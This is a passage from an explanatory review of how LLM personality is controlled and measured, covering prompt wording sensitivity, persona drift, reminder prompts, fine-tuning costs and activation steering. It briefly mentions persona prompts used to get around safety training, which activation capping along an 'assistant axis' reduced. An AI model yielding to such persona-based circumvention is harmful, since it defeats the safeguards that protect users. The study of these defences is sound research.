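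To test how much P² depends on exact phrasing, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase their descriptions five times. They gave each version to GPT-3.5 with the 120-item MPI at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable answer. The differences in scores therefore come almost entirely from the wording rather than chance.

| Trait | Trait name only | Original description | Lowest and highest paraphrase | Average paraphrase |
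|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.12 | 4.54 | 3.67 to 4.25 | 4.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.96 | 4.92 | 4.83 to 4.96 | 4.87 |
| Extraversion | 4.58 | 4.58 | 4.17 to 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Agreeableness | 4.46 | 5.00 | 4.58 to 4.75 | 4.68 |
| Neuroticism | 2.83 | 3.75 | 3.92 to 4.50 | 4.22 |

The original description raised openness 1.04 points above the default of 3.50, while the weakest paraphrase raised it by only 0.17. For neuroticism, all five paraphrases produced higher scores than the original, the highest being 4.50 compared with the original's 3.75.

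Jiang and colleagues call this "moderate sensitivity". That is fair for the scores alone, but the differences between prompting methods are no larger than these changes. With the original wording, P² beat the trait name on openness by 0.42. With an average paraphrase, it would have lost by 0.05. The tie on extraversion would have become a loss of 0.24, and the lead on agreeableness would have shrunk from 0.54 to 0.22. Only the lead on neuroticism would have grown, from 0.92 to 1.39. P²'s advantage on agreeableness and neuroticism persists after rewording, but its advantage on openness may be luck.

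A short calculation shows how much luck to expect. Suppose the scores from different wordings of one method vary with a standard deviation of τ, and a researcher tests k wordings of each of two methods. The difference between the two averages then varies by chance with a standard deviation of

τ · √(2 / k)

The six openness scores give a τ of about 0.28. With one wording per method, the difference between the two methods' scores has a standard deviation of 0.40, so two equally good methods would differ by at least 0.42 around 30% of the time. Using five wordings of each would reduce the standard deviation to 0.18. These estimates assume that the trait-name prompt is as sensitive to wording as the description. This is unknown, because Jiang and colleagues paraphrased only the descriptions.

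### The same prompt on another model

A prompt that raises its target trait doesn't control that trait if other prompts raise it just as much. The next table compares each trait's score under its own P² description with its highest score under any of the other four descriptions.

| Trait | GPT-3.5, own description | GPT-3.5, best other | Alpaca 7B, own description | Alpaca 7B, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
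| Openness | 4.54 | 3.71 | 3.92 | 4.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.92 | 4.75 | 3.96 | 4.50 |
| Extraversion | 4.58 | 3.92 | 4.25 | 4.46 |
| Agreeableness | 5.00 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.83 |
| Neuroticism | 3.75 | 2.12 | 3.46 | 2.71 |

On GPT-3.5, every trait was highest under its own description. On Alpaca, this was true only of agreeableness and neuroticism. Alpaca's conscientiousness description produced more extraversion (4.46) than its extraversion description did (4.25), and so did the descriptions for openness and neuroticism (4.33 each). All five descriptions raised their target trait above the default, so a table of only the target scores would not have shown that some traits were higher under another trait's description.

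Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to size, suggesting that small models can't keep the traits apart. But Alpaca was also trained differently from GPT-3.5, and a larger comparison suggests that training matters a great deal. In *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) tested 12 open models with 3.8 to 46.7 billion parameters, all available in early 2024. They asked each model to take on each of the 16 Myers-Briggs types and, in separate runs, a high level of each Big Five trait. The detailed prompts included definitions and examples of behaviour, and they repeated every test 30 times at each of two temperatures.

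Only SOLAR, Dolphin, NeuralChat and Llama 3 8B matched the requested Myers-Briggs type in roughly half of the runs or more. Four other models matched it 6.2% of the time at the lower temperature. A model that gives the same type for every prompt, as Mistral and Vicuna did, gets this score because it is right for one of the 16 types. La Cava and Tagarelli conclude that most open models are "closed-minded" and keep their own traits.

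Their Big Five results are better, with nine of the 12 models moving at least partly towards the requested trait. Mistral, Mixtral and Falcon hardly responded. A Myers-Briggs answer counts as correct only if all four letters match, whereas a Big Five score can move part of the way. At the lower temperature, Llama 3 8B's conscientiousness score was already at the maximum of 5 and couldn't rise, but its neuroticism score more than tripled.

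Size doesn't explain which of these models responded. Mixtral, the largest, had the same Big Five scores with and without the prompt at the lower temperature, while the neuroticism score of Phi-3, the smallest, more than doubled. Dolphin and NeuralChat are built on the same 7-billion-parameter base as Mistral, which didn't respond, yet they matched the requested type in 65% and 58% of runs at that temperature. What developers did to the base model afterwards apparently determined whether a personality prompt worked, so a prompt written for one model may not work on even a close relative.

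### PERSIST

Personality scores can change even when the model and the personality prompt stay the same. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents PERSIST, which measures this with more than two million answers. The paper's summary describes 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, but its detailed list has 29 models. Six of these, including two Claude models, were used only to test the effect of reasoning. The tests of paraphrasing and conversation history cover the other 23, only four of which have at least 50 billion parameters.

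The models answered the BFI and a 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire. Tosato and colleagues varied five things:

- **Order:** 250 random arrangements of the questions.
- **Wording:** 100 paraphrases of each question, written by a Qwen model and checked by two of the researchers.
- **Persona:** an ordinary assistant, a Buddhist monk, a teacher, and characters with antisocial or schizophrenic symptoms.
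- **Reasoning:** with and without a chain of thought, or at three levels of effort.
- **History:** with and without the earlier questions and answers in the conversation.

Their main measure, s, is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question in different runs. The σ of Jiang and colleagues instead compares answers to different questions. A model that answers in every run that it loves large parties and avoids crowds has an s of 0 but a large σ.

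Larger models had a smaller s, so their answers were more repeatable. They also had a more flattering default profile, with higher scores on the four favourable traits and lower scores on neuroticism and the Dark Triad, often outside the usual human range. Average answers near the end of the scale limit how large s can be. If the average answer on a five-point scale is m, s can't exceed √((5 − m)(m − 1)), which is 1.73 for an average of 4 but only 0.62 for an average of 4.9. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may explain some of the stability of large models.

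Even the models above 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation (s) of more than 0.3. A model reaches 0.3 if it answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth. That is tolerable for many purposes, because trait scores average several items. The BFI has eight extraversion items, so if their errors are independent, the average has an s of 0.3 / √8, or about 0.1. But changing the order of the items can push several answers in the same direction, and then averaging doesn't help much. PERSIST found that reordering alone could cause large shifts in trait scores.

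Paraphrasing the questions made the four largest models less consistent than reordering alone did, while the smaller models showed no clear difference. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the large models more consistent and the small ones much less consistent. Both findings about the large models have very low p-values. A signed-rank test on four models can't give a p-value below 0.125, so the tests must have pooled many questions from each model. That makes them good evidence about these four models but weaker evidence about large models in general.

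Reasoning made answers more variable in all the model families tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Tosato and colleagues think a model writes a different justification in each run, which leads to a different answer. They ran these tests at temperature 0.6, so two runs can diverge at many points in a long chain of thought. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models also became more confident in each answer when they reasoned, so confidence is a poor guide to whether a model would give the same answer again.

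The personas strongly changed average scores in the expected directions but had mixed effects on consistency. The Buddhist monk's answers varied less than the assistant's, and those of the character with schizophrenia varied more. Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency could be a warning sign of a harmful persona. Erratic answers may instead be part of how models portray schizophrenia, which would mean the persona prompt was working.

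The researchers found about as much variation after rewriting items that make no sense for a chatbot, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", so those items don't seem to explain the variation. They conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. This goes further than their evidence, which consists of questionnaire answers and includes no comparison with how much people's answers change when they retake a test. In practice, a single run of a questionnaire gives a score but doesn't show how much the next run would differ.

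### Persona drift and its possible causes

Conversation history affects more than questionnaire answers. A prompted personality can fade as a conversation gets longer, which researchers call persona drift. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by having two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts talk to each other for eight rounds. The researchers then replaced the other speaker's message at each round with a test question and scored the reply with a small program. For the instruction "Always reply in French", for example, the program estimated how likely the reply was to be in French.

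Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less as each conversation went on, and it had drifted substantially within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Both models are long out of date, and only some of the 100 system prompts concerned character, but later studies still use the test method this work introduced and cite its explanation for the drift.

The explanation is that the system prompt loses its share of the model's attention. To produce each new token, a model weighs all the earlier tokens, and in each of its attention heads these weights add up to 1. If the system prompt has n tokens and α₁ to αₙ are their weights, its share is

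π = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

If attention were spread equally over all tokens, a 100-token prompt would have a 10% share after 1,000 tokens and 1% after 10,000. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, the measured share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The number of tokens therefore can't fully explain the drop, and the arrival of text the model didn't write seems to matter. Li and colleagues say they observed falling attention and drift together but did not prove that one causes the other.

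A model can also copy the style of another speaker's messages. In the same experiment, the chatbot gradually began to follow the other speaker's system prompt, which it had never seen, because that speaker's messages showed the style. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found a similar influence between newer models in 20-turn debates. Models that talked to a copy of themselves settled into a recognisable style of their own, whatever the topic. When different models talked, each moved towards the other's style, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners and changed little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

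In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) tested a remedy for this kind of imitation. They stored the conversation in a neutral form and relabelled it before every reply, so that the replying model's messages were marked as its own and the rest as its partner's. To measure drift, they compared the model's answers to questions about its character's concerns, emotions and motivations with those it had given before the conversation. Drift was lower on all three models, and human checks found no remaining cases of one speaker mirroring the other. Relabelling barely changes the length of the text or the position of the prompt, so falling attention alone can't explain the drift it prevented. The remedy probably matters most when two models talk to each other, since an ordinary chatbot already receives the user's messages under a separate label.

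A third possible cause is a return to the default assistant. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, gave DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash a sarcastic persona, a cold persona or none, and had them respond to 100 fixed scripts of 100 user messages each. Every persona received the same messages, so users' reactions to sarcasm or coldness could not influence the result. They conclude that the models observably regress to the default, and they treat this as a sign of how much control the provider keeps over a model's style. Such a regression would fit the idea that training steadily pulls models towards warmth and politeness, although a cold character would also become warmer if it imitated a friendly user.

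### The assistant axis

In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default assistant inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then subtracted the average over all fully played roles from the average for the default assistant:

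v = a(assistant) − average of a(role)

The resulting direction v is the assistant axis. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the model behaves as it ordinarily does.

Three other models then played users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in emotional conversations resembling therapy and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. The models therefore drifted mostly in response to what the user had just written, and the drift looked gradual because the subject changed gradually.

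This complicates the idea that a prompted character steadily returns to the default. The models had no system prompt and drifted away from the assistant persona, whereas a prompted character is supposed to drift towards it. If the latest message matters as much for prompted characters, a request for a checklist should make a model playing a melancholy poet sound like an assistant for a turn, and a confession from the user might bring the poet back. This is a prediction, since Lu and colleagues didn't test prompted Big Five traits in long conversations, but it is a reason to test a prompt on different subjects as well as in conversations of different lengths.

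They also tried to prevent drift by capping activations. Whenever a reply's position on the axis fell below a threshold τ, they moved it back up to τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and ⟨h, v⟩ is its position along v. The cap cut harmful replies to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. But it stabilises the default assistant, so it would hinder a developer who wants a sarcastic or anxious character.

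### Reminders

Developers who can change only the prompt can repeat it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) compared ways to repeat the prompt in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four models rated the latest part of the conversation on an 18-item ADHD scale from 0 to 54.

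The researchers tested two fixed messages. One was a short reminder, "Remember your persona specified in the system prompt", followed by a request to reflect it naturally. The other repeated the whole persona. They sent each message either at three fixed points or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. In another condition, a separate model compared each symptom's ratings with their starting values and wrote a new instruction of two to four sentences. Each message was visible to the student model for only one reply.

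| Message | Timing | First score | Last score | Decline per rating after the second | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Short reminder | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder | after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Whole persona | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Whole persona | after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

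Without a reminder, current models lost almost three quarters of the symptoms they had shown at the start, so drift has not disappeared since 2024. Every kind of message slowed the decline. Waiting for drift before sending one gave no clear overall advantage and didn't reduce the number of messages, since the threshold usually triggered at least three. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, although the difference was not significant within either symptom level alone.

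The tailored instruction did far better than the rest, but the comparison was biased in its favour. The monitoring model was given the ratings on the same 18 items that determined the final score, so it could tailor its instructions to the student to exactly what the judges would rate. It was also given a summary of recent behaviour, which the other conditions lacked. It is unclear whether readers would find the student more convincing.

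The timing of the losses suggests that a developer might repeat the persona after the first few turns. With the tailored instruction, about 6 of the 7.7 points lost had already gone by the second rating, but no message could affect the ratings before the third. The developer might then keep repeating the persona regularly, because the effect of a repetition was short-lived. With three fixed repetitions of the whole persona, the score rose by 0.8 on average over intervals that contained one and fell by 5.2 over intervals that didn't.

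Some of the measured decline may come from speakers not repeating themselves rather than from drift. A student who has already told a friend about the forgotten homework has little reason to mention it again, and the judges saw only the latest four turns. Leins and colleagues also note that models can still describe their persona correctly when asked after their spontaneous behaviour has changed. A questionnaire late in the conversation could therefore miss real drift, while a count of visible symptoms could exaggerate it.

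When a model loses its intended manner in a long conversation, a reminder restores it more reliably than shortening the conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on transcripts of long coding sessions and found that many lost their usual assistant manner, some almost immediately and others after tens of steps. A single prompt restating the intended manner largely restored it. Coding agents often compress a long history into a summary to save space, but over 169 such compressions the average change in the persona score was close to zero.

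A developer should also check that the prompt is still there before blaming drift. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines an agent whose system prompt went missing when a saved session resumed. The conversation still contained traces of the persona, but no instruction to play that character. Several agent programs have had this fault, which rewording the prompt would not fix.

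### A test protocol

A developer who wants to compare two personality prompts can cover these sources of variation with a fairly small experiment:

1. **Conditions.** Use the exact model version, temperature and reasoning setting planned for the product. Add two controls, no personality prompt and the neutral sentence "You are a person."
2. **Wordings.** Write five paraphrases of each prompt, including the simple one that serves as the baseline.
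3. **Tasks.** Write ten situations, two for each Big Five trait, that the model must respond to in its own words. Add a questionnaire with equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items, and send each item as a separate request.
4. **Samples.** Collect three replies for every combination.
5. **Turns.** Prepare two scripted conversations of 20 turns, one about a practical task and one about something personal. Test at turn 2 and turn 20. Ask each test question in a copy of the conversation, so that it can't influence later turns.
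6. **Scoring.** Have judges who can't see the prompt rate all five traits in every reply. If the judges are models, have people check a sample.

Testing two prompts in five wordings each, with ten situations, three samples, two scripts and two test points, produces 1,200 written replies. The two controls add 240. The 1,200 replies are not independent evidence about which prompt is better, so the developer should first average the replies for each wording and then compare the five averages for one prompt with the five for the other.

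A prompt passes the first check if the target trait moves in the right direction under every wording and moves further than any untargeted trait. To measure drift, compare the prompted model with the unprompted one at the same turn, because the default profile can change during a conversation too. The share of the effect that survives is

retention = (prompted − unprompted at turn 20) / (prompted − unprompted at turn 2)

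Suppose extraversion at turn 2 is 4.6 with the prompt and 3.6 without it, and at turn 20 it is 4.1 with the prompt and 3.7 without it. The prompt's effect has fallen from 1.0 to 0.4, so 40% of it remains. The prompted score fell by only 0.5, so the loss would look smaller from that score alone. If 40% is too little, the developer can repeat the persona every few turns and rerun the test at turn 20. The developer needs to repeat the whole test whenever the provider replaces the model.

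## Prompting compared with fine-tuning and activation steering

Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training, so the personality is already there when a conversation starts. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged but alters the numbers the model computes while it writes. Jiang and colleagues chose prompting partly because they considered it more practical than fine-tuning for models too large to adapt easily. They also used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, which gave them no access to its weights. Other common arguments for prompting are that one model can play any number of characters and that a developer can read a prompt and delete it at any time.

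### The cost of training and the cost of a prompt

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (which shows how to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that guide each update. A model with 175 billion parameters, the size Jiang and colleagues give for GPT-3.5, therefore needs

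175 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes = 2.8 × 10¹² bytes = 2.8 terabytes

before counting the activations for the training text. That would fill 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running the same model at 2 bytes per weight takes 350 gigabytes, or five processors.

Recent personality studies avoid most of this expense with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

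W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only B and A, and r is small. For a table of 12,288 by 12,288 weights and an r of 8, the correction has about 197,000 numbers instead of 151 million, or 0.13%. Suppose the adapters for the whole model contain 0.1% as many parameters as the model. Training them takes 2.8 gigabytes, and holding the frozen weights takes another 350. A variant called QLoRA stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which brings the total down to about 90 gigabytes.

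Small models need much less memory to fine-tune than large ones. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for open models with up to 8 billion parameters on a single 80-gigabyte processor, and each run took 14 to 32 hours. Training all the parameters of the largest model would have needed 128 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter.

A prompt costs nothing to train, but the model has to read it every time. A 100-token description sent with a million requests adds

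100 × 1,000,000 = 100 million input tokens

Suppose a service charges $1 per million tokens. Sending a 100-token personality description with each of a million requests would then cost $100. Prompt caching lowers this cost. The service stores its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt, reuses them when another request begins with exactly the same text, and charges less for those tokens. If the discount were 90%, the description would cost $10. The description has to come before anything that varies between requests, and some services cache only long prompts, so 100 tokens may qualify only as part of a longer set of fixed instructions.

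If training makes the description unnecessary, it pays for itself after

N = T / (k · p)

requests, where T is the cost of training, k is the number of tokens saved per request and p is the price of a token. A 32-hour run at $2 an hour costs $64. It would pay for itself after 640,000 requests without caching and 6.4 million with it. Adapters lower T and caching lowers p, so they move the break-even point in opposite directions. The sum also leaves out collecting the training data, testing the result and hosting a private model, which can easily cost more than the run itself.

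Fine-tuning saves more tokens when it replaces a long prompt. OpenAI reports that Indeed, a job site, cut its prompts by 80% by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, which helped it grow from under one million messages a month to about 20 million. Indeed used the model to explain job recommendations, though, and few personality descriptions are long enough for fine-tuning to save that much.

### Many characters, and instructions that people can read

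Full fine-tuning for 32 characters would require 32 copies of the model, or about 11 terabytes of storage at 175 billion parameters. Adapters of the size assumed above take 350 megabytes each, so a server can keep one copy of the model and switch adapters between requests. Prompting is therefore no longer the only way for one model to play many characters. It still has the advantage for a character nobody planned for, because a developer can write a prompt in a minute, whereas a new adapter needs examples and a training run.

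A developer can switch off a fine-tuned adapter or set a steering vector's strength to zero about as quickly as they can delete a paragraph from a prompt. With all three methods, earlier replies stay in the conversation, and the model may keep imitating them.

Prompting's lasting advantage is that people can read the prompt. A lawyer or a psychologist can object to the word "unkind" in a description, but not to anything in a list of 175 million numbers. However, the paraphrases of the P² descriptions showed that people can't tell how strongly a prompt will work by reading it. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, also call prompting flexible but brittle, because experienced users can change or get around instructions fairly easily.

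### Personality settings and fine-tuning at OpenAI

ChatGPT users can choose a personality without writing a prompt. The "Base style and tone" menu offers ready-made styles, including Professional, Candid and Quirky, which were added about a month before December 19, 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. The controls announced that day are closer to graded trait prompts. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji to "More", "Default" or "Less", according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Warmth and enthusiasm overlap with agreeableness and extraversion, but none of the four settings resembles neuroticism or openness.

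ChatGPT's style settings can be overridden much as prompts can. A chosen style applies to all of a user's chats, including existing ones, but OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may override it. Instructions during a conversation can also change or hide the style. Users who want something more specific can write custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends for telling ChatGPT how to respond.

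Developers who build their own products use the system message instead. OpenAI also used to store reusable prompts for them, but according to its *Deprecations*, it scheduled that service to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told developers to move the text into their own code. Its evaluation platform was due to close the same day. Developers now have to maintain both the prompt and its tests themselves.

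OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning too. Under its published timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training runs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

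The service didn't cover the newest models even before the closure began. An April reply in the developer forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) said that the public documentation listed no GPT-5-family model for fine-tuning. It also confirmed that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano were due to disappear on October 23. After such a change, a developer may need to retest a prompt but doesn't lose it.

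Some developers will miss OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In another thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one describes using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters because a prompt combined with retrieved documents hadn't given a consistent enough personality. For ordinary developers who want one of OpenAI's leading models, closed weights are a stronger argument for prompting in late 2026 than they were when Indeed trained GPT-3.5 Turbo. To train or steer a personality, these developers now have to choose a different model, usually one with open weights.

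### Training on dialogues

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *BIG5-CHAT* that many personality prompts describe behaviour that makes no sense for a text-only model, such as being the life of the party. The descriptions also often come from the same questionnaires that researchers use to score the result. Training a model on how real people write might avoid both problems.

Li and colleagues built their training data in several steps:

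1. They took 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with the authors' Big Five scores and trained five copies of Llama 3 8B on them, one for each trait.
2. They used each copy as an "expert" that influences another model's choice of words. At each step the combined score for every possible next token is z = z_base + γ · z_expert, where γ sets the strength of the expert's influence.
3. The combined models replied to 10,000 social situations from an existing collection, once for each end of each trait. This gave 100,000 short dialogues.

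In one example, the high-openness reply is a suggestion to get some snacks to make things more fun, and the low-openness reply is a request to stick to the plan. The data come from humans only indirectly, because GPT-3.5 wrote the original situations and a model wrote the replies. The Facebook users were also young, with a median age of 22.

The researchers then trained adapters for Llama 3 8B and 70B in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the replies for the requested end of a trait. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also shows it the reply for the opposite end, y₋, and minimises

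−log σ( β · [Δ(y₊) − Δ(y₋)] )

Here y₊ is the wanted reply, Δ(y) is how much training has raised the log-probability of reply y, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the log-probability of the wanted reply rises relative to that of the unwanted one.

The table gives the average scores over the five traits when the researchers asked for the high end and the low end.

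| Test and model | Instruction prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI, 8B | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| BFI, 70B | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| IPIP-NEO, 8B | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| IPIP-NEO, 70B | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting. On the 70B model, training did better only at the low end, by 0.2 or 0.3 points, because the prompt had already pushed the high scores to the top of the scale. Results on the 8B model are mixed. After DPO, its neuroticism score on the IPIP-NEO was 3.8 when asked for high neuroticism and 3.7 when asked for low, so DPO gave almost no control over that trait. With the plain prompt, the scores were 4.2 and 2.6.

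The trained models still received a prompt that named the trait and the level, so the comparison is between a prompt alone and a prompt plus training. It doesn't show that training can replace the prompt. A few-shot prompt with ten of the dialogues did worse than the plain instruction on the 70B model, with averages of 4.1 and 2.2 on the BFI. Examples of a trait apparently help less in a prompt than as training data.

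Supervised fine-tuning has a clearer advantage in preserving the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues tested the 70B model on social reasoning, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and general knowledge.

| Test and requested trait | No personality | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests, average of high ends | 54.5 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics, low conscientiousness | 59.8 | 32.1 | 62.5 | 54.4 |
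| Mathematics, high neuroticism | 59.8 | 29.1 | 59.4 | 22.1 |

Prompting the model to act careless or anxious roughly halved its mathematics score, while supervised fine-tuning hardly affected it. This difference matters for a tutor or an assistant that should sound nervous but still get the mathematics right. However, the fine-tuned model describes itself as careless and still does mathematics as well as before, so training may have changed its style and self-description but not its behaviour. Its common-sense score rose from 53.7 to about 79 for almost every trait, which probably has little to do with personality. Training may have made the model better at giving answers in the expected format.

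### Training on essays and public meetings

Rajput and colleagues used less carefully prepared data. They had 2,467 essays, averaging about 770 words, in which people wrote about whatever was on their minds. The writers' Big Five traits were labelled as high or low. Rajput and colleagues trained four open models and GPT-3.5 to write such essays for given profiles. When tested, each model wrote an essay for the requested profile and then answered the IPIP-NEO. About 300 essays were removed from the training set under OpenAI's moderation rules on personal data, a problem that doesn't arise with a prompt made of adjectives.

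The training made questionnaire answers 15 to 33% less variable across the models, in all three answer formats. But the best trained model matched the requested combination of high and low traits in only 3 of 32 cases, the same as Gemma 7B without training. Random guessing would match one case on average, and three or more about 8% of the time. Adding half of the questionnaire to the training data didn't help, and neither did using versions of the models without safety training.

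Requiring all five traits to be right is a strict test. If a model gets each trait right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole profile right with probability q⁵. Even a model that was right 80% of the time on each trait would match only about a third of the profiles. Rajput and colleagues' three successes out of 32 correspond to a q of about 0.62, which is still compatible with modest control over individual traits. They rightly warn that single-trait results can hide a low success rate on whole profiles, and this warning applies equally to most of the prompting studies.

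The essays are a likely cause of the failure. One writer labelled as introverted describes going out and says they "had a blast", but mostly writes about being stuck at home under a family's rules. Rajput and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classified this writer as extraverted and got the other four traits right. Each BIG5-CHAT reply was written to show one end of one trait, which makes the replies easier to learn from. The steadier answers may also simply be closer to the middle of the scale.

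Training has worked better for a different task, imitating a particular person. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) turned recordings of a US appeals court, a school board and a New Zealand district council into transcripts that identify each speaker. They used QLoRA to train three open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters to speak as these officials, then simulated whole meetings. They gave the untrained versions a prompt containing a description of the official, sample statements and figures such as how often the person asks questions.

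A classifier trained on the real transcripts predicted who was supposed to be speaking. The researchers measured persona drift as the classifier's accuracy in the last tenth of a meeting minus its accuracy in the first tenth. The changes are in percentage points, with standard errors over the three institutions.

| Model | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Change, prompted | Change, fine-tuned |
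|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16% | 23% | −18 ± 10 | −5 ± 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 28% | −4 ± 5 | −9 ± 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 15% | 31% | −10 ± 13 | +10 ± 7 |

Fine-tuning made the speakers more recognisable in every model. Its effect on drift is less certain. Prompted personas drifted more than trained ones on GPT-OSS and Qwen but less on Llama, and the standard errors are large. On a second measure, whether a classifier for one official labels a reply as genuine, prompted Llama and Qwen showed no decline. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that trained models sometimes improved during a meeting because their training examples also began in the middle of a discussion.

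A small change to the prompt also rivalled fine-tuning at getting models to hold votes. Fine-tuned Llama and Qwen tried to hold a vote in about 30% of the cases that called for one, compared with 9% and 16% for the prompted versions. Adding times to the agenda and having the prompted speakers state the time raised the prompted rates to 59% and 50%. The prompted models had missed votes because the original prompt left out the time, not because of a limit of prompting itself.

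### Steering activations

Activation steering looks for a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, then pushes the model along it. Frising and Balcells had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. They put the resulting self-descriptions into prompts and recorded the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. For each trait and layer, they fitted

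s = wᵀa + b

where s is a trait score, a is the average activation for characters with that score, and w and b are what the regression learns. The vector w gives the direction r for the trait. To steer, they changed the activation h at the last token of the input in every layer:

h ← h + α · r

A positive α steers the model toward the trait, and a negative α steers it away. When α was above about 0.4 or below about −0.4, the model wrote gibberish.

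In the test, the model had to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Steering moved its choices from one set to the other. But when the prompt also contained a description of an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength. Steering also had little effect on open-ended replies. Frising and Balcells suggest that written instructions dominate steering.

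This is good evidence that a clear prompt overrides a weak intervention, but the general claim is doubtful because the researchers intervened at only one token and the forced-choice test covered only extraversion. Changing the activations can sometimes override an explicit character. Lu and colleagues did this for many harmful persona prompts by capping activations along the assistant axis.

Deng and colleagues change individual neurons instead. They prompt a model to be, say, extraverted and then introverted, and compare how often each neuron is active:

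δ = P(active | extraverted) − P(active | introverted)

Neurons with a δ above 0.1 count as extraverted and those below −0.1 as introverted. The method identifies around 20,000 such neurons in Llama 3 8B. To make the model more extraverted, it raises the activations of the extraverted neurons, with larger increases for neurons with a larger δ, and prevents the activations of the introverted neurons from going above zero. The method needs no training, but it needs personality prompts to find the neurons.

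The next table averages Deng and colleagues' automatic ratings over the five traits, where 10 means perfect expression of both ends.

| Model | One adjective | Description | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.39 | 9.43 | 9.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.55 | 8.27 | 9.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.98 | 7.41 | 8.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.91 | 8.86 | 9.15 |

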